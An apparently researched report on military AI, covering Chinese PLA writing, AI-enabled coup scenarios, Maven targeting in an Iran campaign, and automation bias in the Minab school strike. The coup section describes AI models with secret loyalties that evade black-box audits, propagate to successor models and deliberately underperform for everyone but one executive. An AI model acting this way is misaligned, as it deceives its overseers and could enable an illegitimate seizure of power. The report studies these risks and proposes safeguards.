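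The Pentagon had set July as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. It missed the deadline and, by the time Kane and Chaudhry wrote in mid-August, had said nothing about their progress. One missed deadline doesn't prove much, and the department may have reasons to keep results secret. American forces also used Maven Smart System heavily in Iran, so adoption can be fast where a commander has an urgent need and a system that already works. The Pentagon has not yet shown that it can adopt AI that quickly across the whole department.

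### What Chinese military authors see as the obstacles

Intelligentization is the Chinese military's term for building AI into its forces. In 2020 Xi Jinping named it the last of three steps towards a world-class military by mid-century. Mechanization gives the forces modern weapons in large numbers, informatization digitizes and connects the data from those weapons, and intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

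Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Many of the writers were enthusiastic about faster kill chains, but they also described serious obstacles. One is a shortage of real data, especially on air combat and underwater operations. The writers suggest collecting more data in varied operational settings, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that can learn from small samples. Another obstacle is that drones and sensors need to exchange large amounts of data over links that an enemy will try to jam.

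Officers are another obstacle. Several authors write that commanders must learn what to ask an AI system and when to doubt its answers. Others worry about "information cocoons", in which commanders consider only the options the software presents, or about enemies who plant backdoors, fake signals and false maps. Two expect AI to "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it. Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted much the same problems, and American forces face many of them too.

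The PLA has made some progress. Local units report using AI to manage warehouses, and in 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to run its networks. State television reported in January 2026 that researchers were testing swarms in which one operator controls more than 200 drones. But Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate many AI agents. They caution that journal articles may not reflect what units do, and that official media may leave out weaknesses. China could also benefit from its large civilian drone and self-driving vehicle industries, the kind of commercial spread Horowitz described.

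Better AI might even help most where the PLA is weakest. The PLA has complained for years about the "five incapables", its phrase for officers who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether the PLA uses more advanced AI to make up for these failings. If that worked, China could gain some of the benefits of a capable officer corps without first training one.

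## The view that AI could free rulers from depending on people

An army that uses AI to make up for its bad officers also depends less on its good ones. If machines could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would no longer depend on people who can refuse orders.

### Why every ruler needs supporters

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin pointed out that Vladimir Putin cannot collect Russia's taxes himself or hold all of its army's guns. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists built a theory on this dependence in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They use the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a ruler needs. A ruler stays in power by making these people better off than a challenger would.

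Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on staying in power. If the coalition has 1,000 members, he can pay each $1 million. If it has ten million, he can pay each only $100, and he could do more for them by building roads and schools that they can all use. The theory therefore predicts that leaders who need millions of votes will provide more public services than dictators who need a few generals and officials.

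If AI automated police and tax offices, a ruler would have a smaller coalition to satisfy and less reason to look after everyone else. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Wiblin that industrialisation helped democracy to emerge, because countries gained from having an educated and free population, and that AI could reverse this. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) draws a comparison with governments funded by oil instead of taxes on their citizens, which often become less accountable. Taxes on AI companies might have the same effect.

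### When soldiers refuse

On 11 March 1917, troops in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, shot dozens of demonstrators. The next morning, soldiers of the Volinsky regiment, who had done some of the shooting, killed their commander and refused to go out again. They went to nearby barracks to win over other units, and most of the garrison joined the revolt within two days. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated on 15 March.

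*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025), an article on the legal website Lawfare, describes a more recent case in which soldiers held back without openly mutinying. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle, and when he pointed it at her, she asked if he was ashamed of himself. He backed down. Legislators voted against martial law that night, and Yoon lost office the following April.

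Tokson argues that automated forces would not hesitate in this way, and that replacing officials with software would also remove the people who leak evidence of abuses. The argument applies to small jurisdictions too. A local sheriff with automated police would need few or even no deputies to agree with him.

Human refusal is an unreliable check, though. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, and the army replaced him and sent the troops in anyway. Refusal brings down a government only if enough people join in, and each of them has to guess whether the others will. A ruler might therefore need to replace only a few units with machines that will certainly obey, because everyone else would then expect a mutiny to fail.

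### How AI could enable a coup

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Few took place in mature democracies, where soldiers are usually loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Forethought argues that AI could make coups possible even in these countries if it becomes better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

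One danger is that developers build AI that openly obeys a single leader. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis. As commander-in-chief, the head of state has a respectable reason to want the robots to follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both him and the law, but in the rush nobody decides what they should do when the two conflict. He could later give an illegal order and the robots would carry it out, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

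An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks an executive at an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. Today, hundreds of people help build a frontier model, and some of them would probably notice the attempt. If AI did their jobs, the executive could tell it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would do the same to its successor, and the company might eventually supply the army with software that has a secret loyalty tests could not detect.

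Davidson said in 2025 that undetected secret loyalties were not yet a risk, because models were too crude to hide an agenda from anyone who tested them with enough inputs. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that questioning small test models from the outside mostly failed to reveal their hidden loyalties, but checking the training data did reveal them.

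The remaining danger is that a few people have the best AI to themselves. Davidson estimates that an executive who secretly diverted 1% of a leading developer's computing power would have the equivalent of a million brilliant people working out how to seize power. These AI systems might hack the army's robots, or design drones for a secret factory to build. AI could also help with a traditional coup. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters who hacked it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded.

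Each of these dangers makes the others worse. AI systems that do research and obey only the executive can build secret loyalties into models without any human seeing it. If he also has better AI than outside auditors, they are less likely to find these loyalties. The secretly loyal models can then perform badly for everyone else, so that only he has access to their full abilities.

This account depends on AI research becoming almost fully automated and on one project getting well ahead of the others. Forethought thinks a coup would be harder, though still possible, if several companies were equally capable, because each could check the others' systems.

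### Amodei's four tools

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, is more concerned with what governments could do. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. He writes that the need for human helpers limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, since there are things many people will not do, and that autocracies with powerful enough AI would have no such limit. He worries most about four tools:

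- Autonomous weapons. Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat a foreign army, then follow every citizen around at home.
- Surveillance. AI could break into most computers, read what people write to each other and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
- Propaganda. A personal AI agent that had known someone for years could gradually change most of their opinions.
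- Strategic advice. A "virtual Bismarck" could plan diplomacy and war, and work out how best to use the other three.

Only the drones replace the people who might refuse orders. Surveillance could stop those people from organising, as the Volinsky soldiers did when they went from barracks to barracks, and propaganda could remove their wish to refuse. If these tools work as well as Amodei expects, a ruler might therefore keep a human army and have little to fear from it. He is describing future AI, and he notes that most of the drones in Ukraine are not fully autonomous.

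Amodei fears the Chinese Communist Party most, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second, other undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for him. He also has a commercial interest in some of his conclusions, since he wants democracies to arm themselves with AI and his company, Anthropic, sells it to American defence and intelligence agencies.

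### A stronger state and a captured state

AI can make a state stronger without giving anyone in it more personal power. If a tax office uses AI to catch evaders but every case still goes before an independent court, the government collects more money and the president still can't use the tax office to ruin a rival. Conversely, if a company executive secretly makes the army's drones loyal to himself, he could take over the state even though it is no stronger against its enemies.

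A stronger state may be easier to capture. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Tokson points out that cameras with AI could catch almost everyone in a city speeding or jaywalking. American police are allowed to arrest people for minor offences, so a mayor could have his critics arrested without changing any law. Forethought worries that national leaders could use the same kind of selective enforcement to weaken their opponents long before anyone spoke of a coup.

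In China, the Party already controls the state. AI might help the whole Party against the public, or it might help one leader against the rest of the Party, which can currently remove him. Senior officials are best placed to stop a leader from gaining that power over the Party, but they might welcome AI that strengthens the Party against the public.

Amodei thinks that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each government could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

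### What a ruler would still depend on

Robots and data centres need chips, electricity and repairs, so a ruler who no longer depended on soldiers would depend on the people who provide these things. Forethought responds that AI will do physical work as well. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But building a robot that can do everything a repair crew does would take major technical advances, and until then the crew can still go on strike.

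Some of these people would have more influence than others. Engineers at a power station could shut down a data centre within hours, unless it had its own supply. A foreign chip maker that stopped deliveries would do little harm at first, because the installed chips would keep working for years. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking equipment the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and thinks China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing the best chips. Cutting off the chip supply could keep a ruler from building an automated army, but would be slow to stop an existing one.

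A ruler would also have to trust whoever built the machines. If he replaced 100,000 soldiers with drones from one company, he would no longer need to fear a mutiny, but a few engineers might be able to turn the whole force against him. In Bueno de Mesquita's theory, he would have a smaller coalition that was cheaper to pay, but each member would be harder to replace. A challenger would also need fewer supporters. For these reasons, a cautious dictator might keep his soldiers.

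This is a good reason to doubt that AI will make existing rulers secure. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because an engineer or executive who overthrew the ruler would then control the same machines. Forethought treats such people as likely coup leaders for this reason.

The strongest reason to think the near-term risk is lower is that armies and ministries would replace people gradually, and courts, legislatures and the press would see it happening. Forethought agrees that full automation will take time, but replies that military competition will push armies to automate, and that a war or the threat of one could make them rush. A coup would not need extensive automation, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Courts, legislatures and the press would also be unable to see secret loyalties built into AI systems.

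People may also fail to stop a takeover they can see. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won office. Over the next 10 to 20 years, the government removed nearly all the checks on its power, often with broad public support. It did this without AI. Still, a gradual takeover gives opponents many chances to resist, and the fast, secret versions all assume AI far more advanced than any that exists.

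The argument also tends to assume that machines will obey whoever commands them. Developers can train AI to refuse illegal orders, and a well-designed system might refuse more consistently than frightened conscripts. The Volinsky soldiers fired on the crowd the day before they mutinied. Whether automation weakens the check therefore depends largely on who writes the machines' instructions and who can change them later.

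### Proposed safeguards

Forethought wants developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. It also wants armies to buy from several independent suppliers and divide control of their autonomous weapons, so that nobody could command enough of them for a coup. One way to divide control is to keep the ordinary chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines. A general who wanted to use all of them would still need many people to agree. Forethought more tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

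In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes banning both the police and the army from using such weapons domestically. He also suggests that a court or legal panel could hold an off switch. Forethought also wants an off switch that does not rely on the AI's own judgement. Generals would probably object that an enemy might find a way to use it. Tokson argues that police robots should never use deadly force to protect themselves, since a robot is property, and that local civilian boards should decide which crimes AI may police.

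Forethought would let auditors examine a model's training data and inner workings, as well as its answers, to find secret loyalties. Companies would also need security that their own chief executives can't bypass, such as a rule that several people must review every change to the code.

A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has since tested that claim. Other powerful people would also have a reason to defend the safeguards, because they would lose influence without them. And many would-be usurpers are opportunists who might never try without an easy chance. These factors would probably reduce the number of attempts, but they would do little to stop a popular leader who has already won over the legislature and the courts.

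Some safeguards conflict with other aims. A single national AI project might be easier to protect from foreign spies, which would help a leading state keep its lead. But it would also give the people in charge the exclusive access that Forethought fears, and leave no independent company with the skill to check their work. Forethought therefore advises against centralising unless other dangers make it necessary.

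Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies, where legislatures and courts could impose them. In an autocracy, the ruler would have to accept limits on himself. For autocracies, Amodei mainly proposes denying China chips and chip-making tools. He thinks this would slow China down for a few years at most, until it can make its own.

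## Does AI let a small staff direct a large force?

The officers who plan operations are among the people a ruler might want to replace. Their number also limits how many weapons a state can use at once, because someone has to find each target and assign a weapon to it. In the United States, Maven Smart System already does part of this work. It has very probably reduced the number of people needed to choose and assign targets, but the best-known figures overstate the reduction.

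### From sensor data to damage assessment

Suppose an American officer wants to destroy a missile launcher in the Middle East. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a think tank in Washington, reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, was feeding Maven from 179 sources of data in 2024. The work then goes roughly as follows:

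- Image-recognition software searches satellite and drone pictures and puts a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
- An analyst checks whether the object in the box really is a launcher.
- The officer selects the launcher, and Maven ranks the nearby aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, using factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel.
- The officer picks one and orders the strike.
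- Drones or satellites show the result, and analysts assess the damage in the same program.

Image recognition mostly saves people from looking at pictures with nothing in them. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through the images the company collects in a day.

Large language models let staff ask questions in ordinary English, summarise intelligence reports and draft possible plans. They can also look for patterns across thousands of detections, such as lorries that image software has flagged near the same tunnel on nine nights out of ten. Anthropic's Claude did this kind of work in Maven during the Iran war, despite a contract dispute between the company and the Pentagon. An anonymous official at the agency that analyses American satellite images has said that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that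 language models added a fivefold gain. CSIS repeats the estimate but gives no supporting measurements.

Much of the time saved by Maven may have little to do with AI. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same people could analyse about 33 times as much without working any faster. Cukor's percentages were an impression, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, similarly says that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. A state could get much of this benefit by connecting its databases well, without a frontier model.

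### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted evidence that AI lets a small staff do the work of a large one comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that was backed by more than 2,000 staff. Many consider that cell the most efficient in American military history.

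Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the exercises in which the corps developed Maven. The exercises start with simulations and end with real units firing at practice targets. Because Maven is still in use, she does not publish how many targets the 20 people handled, how long they took or how many mistakes they made, so outsiders can't check what "matched" means.

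The figure of 2,000 is also doubtful. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a statistical summary of the air war, counts 1,966 people in the entire air operations centre on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. They planned flights for about 1,800 aircraft, along with their refuelling, airspace and rescue missions. Over 30 days, the air force flew only 156 missions against targets it called time-sensitive and 686 against other mobile or urgent ones. If the 2,000 people were the staff of the whole centre, as the numbers suggest, the comparison is between a small team that handles one job and a headquarters that handled dozens.

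The 20 people also had help. At least 21 companies worked on Maven during the exercises, and their engineers adjusted the software when, for example, a change in the weather made the image recognition worse. The corps's own deputy commander gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*, though CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. It would be easy to believe that Maven saved half or three-quarters of the staff, but a saving of 99% would need much better evidence.

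Army leaders want to go further, and have set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### How much AI contributed to the pace in Iran

The United States began its campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The pace fell as the war went on. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gave a total of about 6,000 targets after 13 days. CENTCOM then reported more than 11,000 after 29 days and more than 13,000 after 38 days, on 6 April. The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day. Because these totals are rounded, the daily rates below are approximate.

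| Part of the campaign | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | 5,000 | 420 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 220 |

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which would put the earlier limit at about 100 targets a day. But Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. This implies that American forces were already hitting several hundred targets a day in 2003, so the limit before Maven can't have been 100.

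The air force's own count for 2003 makes the comparison harder still. Coalition aircraft struck 19,898 aim points in 30 days, or about 660 a day, without Maven. An aim point is the spot where a weapon should land, and one airfield may contain dozens, so the number of targets could be far lower. According to Air Force Magazine (2003), 78% of these attacks supported troops on the ground, whereas the campaign in Iran was an air war. Excluding those attacks leaves about 140 aim points a day. The average pace in Iran was about half that of 2003 if one counts all the attacks, but more than twice as high if one excludes those supporting ground troops.

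AI speeds up a campaign only if staff work is holding it back. Suppose planners can prepare 300 targets a day and the available aircraft can strike 350. Software that makes the planners ten times faster would add only 50 strikes a day. CENTCOM counted more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, about one for each target. Some of the bombers flew round trips of more than 30 hours from the United States, which planning software could not shorten.

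Better weapons also raised the pace. Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, reports that Stanley said in a sworn statement that AI helped American forces use just over 2,000 weapons against 2,000 separate targets in four days. In 2003, the air force dropped about three weapons for every two aim points, and a third of those weapons were unguided. A force that needs only one weapon per target can hit more targets with the same aircraft, whether people or AI picked them.

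Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. They had certainly done so in 2003, when the American air commander said that his forces had "more preparation, pre-hostilities, than perhaps some people realize", according to Newman in *The Iraqi File*. CENTCOM's totals for Iran don't separate targets already on file from those found later. The pace may have fallen because American forces worked through a prepared list first, but a shortage of weapons or worthwhile targets could also explain it. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes a strike that killed nearly 200 civilians at a school in Minab to faulty historical data, which suggests that at least some of the files were old.

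Kane and Chaudhry say that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" the first day's targets. The phrase could mean anything from finding the targets to ranking an existing list. RUSI points out that the software does not simply turn raw data into approved targets, and that outsiders don't know how closely people supervised its work in Iran.

The strongest evidence for AI comes from the targets that planners could not have listed in advance. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that some 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic" ones that American forces engaged in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That is about 105 a day, compared with 28 time-sensitive and dynamic missions a day in 2003. The real difference may be smaller, because the 2003 figure counts missions instead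 of targets and excludes attacks on moving Iraqi troops. More cameras would also produce more such targets, and in 2003 the coalition had only 3,200 hours of live video in 30 days, equivalent to four or five cameras filming at any one time. But somebody has to deal with each new target within minutes or hours, which is the job Maven does best.

The Pentagon has also said that its use of AI reached 20 billion tokens in a day. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that this was a peak, not an average, and that the peak had risen about 45-fold. Month to month, use of Maven rose much less, by 89% on classified networks and 38% on unclassified ones. Tokens measure how much text the models read and wrote, so an agent that rereads a 500-page report for every question uses many tokens whether or not its answers are useful. When asked what this use of AI had produced in Iran, the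 Pentagon gave no specific examples.

Prepared target lists, aircraft and guided weapons therefore probably explain most of what happened on the first day. AI probably made more difference later, when staff had to keep finding and assigning new targets for five weeks.

### Ammunition and the 72-hour air plan

An artillery unit that finds targets faster also runs out of shells sooner. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), examines whether AI could also speed up ammunition supply. Staff have to forecast how much each unit will fire, find out what it has left, order more, and plan a route for the lorries. Maven already contains the planned targets, which provide much of the information for the forecast. The weak point is the units' supply reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. With reliable reports and an up-to-date map of safe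 roads, software could keep a draft order ready at all times and produce a delivery plan in minutes.

The other case is the air-tasking cycle, which produces the daily schedule for every military flight in a campaign. The cycle has taken 72 hours since the Vietnam War, and some of its stages overlap.

| Hours before the flights | What staff do | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Set the objectives | Outside the study |
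| 60 to 36 | Choose and rank targets | Replace separate spreadsheets with one shared list |
| 48 to 18 | Choose weapons, then assign aircraft and crews | Gather the facts for choosing weapons, and draft the schedule |
| 18 to 12 | Write the orders | Fill in call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times |

Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the flights. To add a target after that, they have to take an aircraft off another mission, which may leave its escorts and tankers in the wrong place and force changes to a dozen other flights. Staff can do this for a few urgent targets, but not for dozens. The delay repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Beckett, an American air force officer, found that this planning cycle also lagged behind events in the war against Islamic State.

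Delivery companies such as FedEx and UPS rework schedules like this all day as new parcels arrive. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think similar software could draft the aircraft schedule in minutes. With time for officers to review and correct it, this stage might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. They doubt that AI can reliably choose the weapons for each target, and would leave that to experienced people. The comparison with parcel delivery also has limits, because military planners must account for an enemy trying to shoot down their aircraft.

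Neither of these systems exists yet. The main obstacle, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, is access to data. Delivery companies already run software of this size, but much of the data a military version would need is in slides and home-made spreadsheets that belong to individual units. If an air wing records in its own spreadsheet that six aircraft are under repair, a scheduling program that can't read the spreadsheet will assign those aircraft to missions. A better model won't help, because it would still lack that information. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, likewise found in 2025 that restrictive data rules were holding back the Pentagon's plan to connect its command systems.

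Some simpler uses of AI are already in place. RUSI reports that the US Defense Logistics Agency has more than 200 uses for AI and 55 models at various stages of deployment. An intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division has built its own tools in Maven to combine records of people and equipment, and its leaders told DefenseScoop that the tools reduce staff work. The published account does not describe any comparison with a battalion without the tools.

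### What other armies have built

Israel, Ukraine and China are working on similar software, though much less is publicly known about it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Israel's Gospel and Lavender, Ukraine's Delta and several Chinese experiments. They consider these systems substantially different from one another, but all combine intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets.

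Israel used Gospel and Lavender in the Gaza war. Georgia Tech (2026) classes both as decision-support systems. To tell whether Israel saved staff or used the same staff to approve more strikes, one would need figures on how many people reviewed the systems' suggestions and how long they spent doing so.

Delta is more useful to officers near the front. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a hypothetical Ukrainian officer whose software uses heat signatures and supply patterns to identify a ravine that may hide an artillery staging point. The officer requests a strike through Delta while analysts at headquarters are still going through the rest of the data. Because the example is hypothetical, it is evidence of what the designers of such systems want, but not of how often this happens.

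Chinese military authors hope for much the same gains. The articles Wang and colleagues reviewed describe AI as a way to strike faster, run larger operations and cut costs, and one general writes of "instant kills". During the period they studied, the Chinese army's official newspaper ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains, which shows that the idea has official support. But China has not fought a major war in decades, and the articles don't show that a Chinese headquarters could run a campaign like the one in Iran.

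All of this fits the view that military AI will spread. The United States has more experience than its rivals in using it in a long air campaign, but they don't need to invent the basic idea. The hardest part of adopting it may be getting every unit to share its data.

### One headquarters or many small ones

The RAND study of four competitions advises delegating decisions, even if AI lets 20 people do the work of hundreds and a general is tempted to run the whole war from one room. AI at headquarters can combine thousands of reports, but if a platoon discovers that a bridge won't carry its vehicles, the software can't use that fact until the platoon reports it. The enemy will try to jam the report. If the platoon's commander understands the purpose of the attack and has authority to change the plan, the unit can find another crossing without waiting for an answer.

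A large headquarters is also easy to hit. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", where Russia has lost one general after another to precision strikes. RAND had earlier described the American air operations centre as a single point of failure. Cutting a staff from 2,000 people to 20 would let it work from a few vehicles and keep moving, instead of needing a building. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* compares three ways to organise a staff around AI agents and concludes that smaller staffs produce better options sooner than large ones. It adds that they need more computing power, and human experts who can take over if the network fails. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco likewise warn that an army that cuts its staff because its software works will have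 too few people if the software fails.

Delegation suits an army that trusts its junior officers, but a ruler who fears a mutiny may prefer to have a few loyal people send orders straight to every unit, even if the army fights worse. AI makes that arrangement more practical, and software that replaces planners leaves the ruler with fewer officers to persuade. He still needs crews to obey him until machines can do their work too. In Iran, people still flew most of the aircraft, loaded the weapons and refuelled the bombers, and any of them could have refused.

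### What evidence would settle the question

A fair test would give equally trained staffs the same sensors, the same forces and an opponent who uses decoys and jamming. One staff would use Maven with all its AI, and another would use the same connected databases without the AI models, to show how much of the gain comes from putting the data in one place. The testers would measure correct decisions per person, counting the analysts and engineers who help from elsewhere as part of each staff.

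The Pentagon could answer much of the question for Iran from its own records. It presumably knows how many targets were on file before 28 February and how many people worked on targeting, including contractors. The most useful records would show whether aircraft sat ready while staff looked for targets, or approved targets waited for aircraft or weapons. In the first case, staff work limited the number of strikes and faster software would have increased it, while in the second, more AI would have changed little.

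The size of headquarters over the next few years will also help show whether AI lets a small staff direct a large force. So far, the American military has given AI to more and more of its staff. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates from Palantir's claims about growth that it now has roughly 80,000. If the military starts to cut staff posts and can still run a campaign like the one in Iran, that will be much better evidence than the exercises.

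## Are faster decisions made with AI still sound?

An army that uses fewer people to choose targets gains power only if they still choose the right ones. A missile that hits an empty shed leaves the launcher next door intact, and one that hits a school can turn allies and voters against the war. Suppose a headquarters approves 100 targets a day and gets 2% wrong. New software lets it approve 1,000 a day, but the error rate rises to 6%. The number of valid targets hit each day rises from 98 to 940, and the number of mistakes rises from two to 60. A commander fighting tanks in open desert might accept that, but the extra hits may not be worth it if the mistakes include a crowded hospital or another nuclear power's early-warning radar.

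When the American military tested Maven's image recognition software, the software made more mistakes than human analysts did. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then. Analysts can reject its mistakes, but only if they have time to check and are willing to overrule it.

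### How long reviewers have for each target

One person reviewing the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran for 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the work, also without a break, would have about 29 minutes for each target. If they worked twelve-hour shifts, only ten would be on duty at any time, and the time per target would fall to about 14 minutes. Requiring two people to check every target would cut that to about seven minutes.

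These figures show how much checking a given pace allows, not what happened in Iran. The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed the targets, and reviewers could have spent longer on any targets prepared before the war. In 86 seconds, a reviewer can do little more than read the summary on the screen. In half an hour, a reviewer can look at a recent satellite picture and notice a football pitch, but may not be able to find out where an old record came from or get an answer from another agency.

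### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. People may act on its wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because it gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

Better software can make automation bias worse. A review of earlier research, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kane and Chaudhry worry that language models will also make people too trusting because they present precise coordinates and ranked targets in fluent prose, whether or not the facts are right.

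Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. After some practice, each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters made some of the advice wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

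In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials where the AI was right as well as those where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, according to a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex and experience with AI. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the experimenters had described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but that description made little difference to the public.

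Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public. This probably overstates the cadets' distrust, because the figure seems to include those who had the right answer from the start and had no reason to change it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice, and the study analyses 516, nearly all of them. Kahn and colleagues caution that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

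These results are encouraging, but the cadets' task was easier to get right than real targeting. Each cadet had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the software's yellow box first. The cadets also had no superior demanding 1,000 targets by morning. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, which appear to have mattered more in the worst known targeting mistake of the Iran war.

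### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The television station KEYT reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame, but on 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible.

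The Pentagon has not published its full investigation. Most of the detail comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg News, and whose accounts other news organisations have repeated. They describe an error that began long before the war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* gives the following sequence:

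- By 2017, satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound.
- Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.
- In 2019, an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database.
- Staff reviewed the building again in later years, but did not update that database.

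The rush to start the war removed several chances to catch the mistake. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* says work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes with Maven. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest safer ways to attack, and nobody from those teams reviewed the school. Some CENTCOM staff relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag this record. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

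RUSI calls the strike a human error, not a machine error. People did fail to correct the false information in the database, and no public evidence suggests that Maven malfunctioned. But the officials' account also describes automation bias. If staff thought the software was checking for old data, they had less reason to check for it themselves. A planner without AI could have made the same mistake from the same database, but would probably have had more time to notice it.

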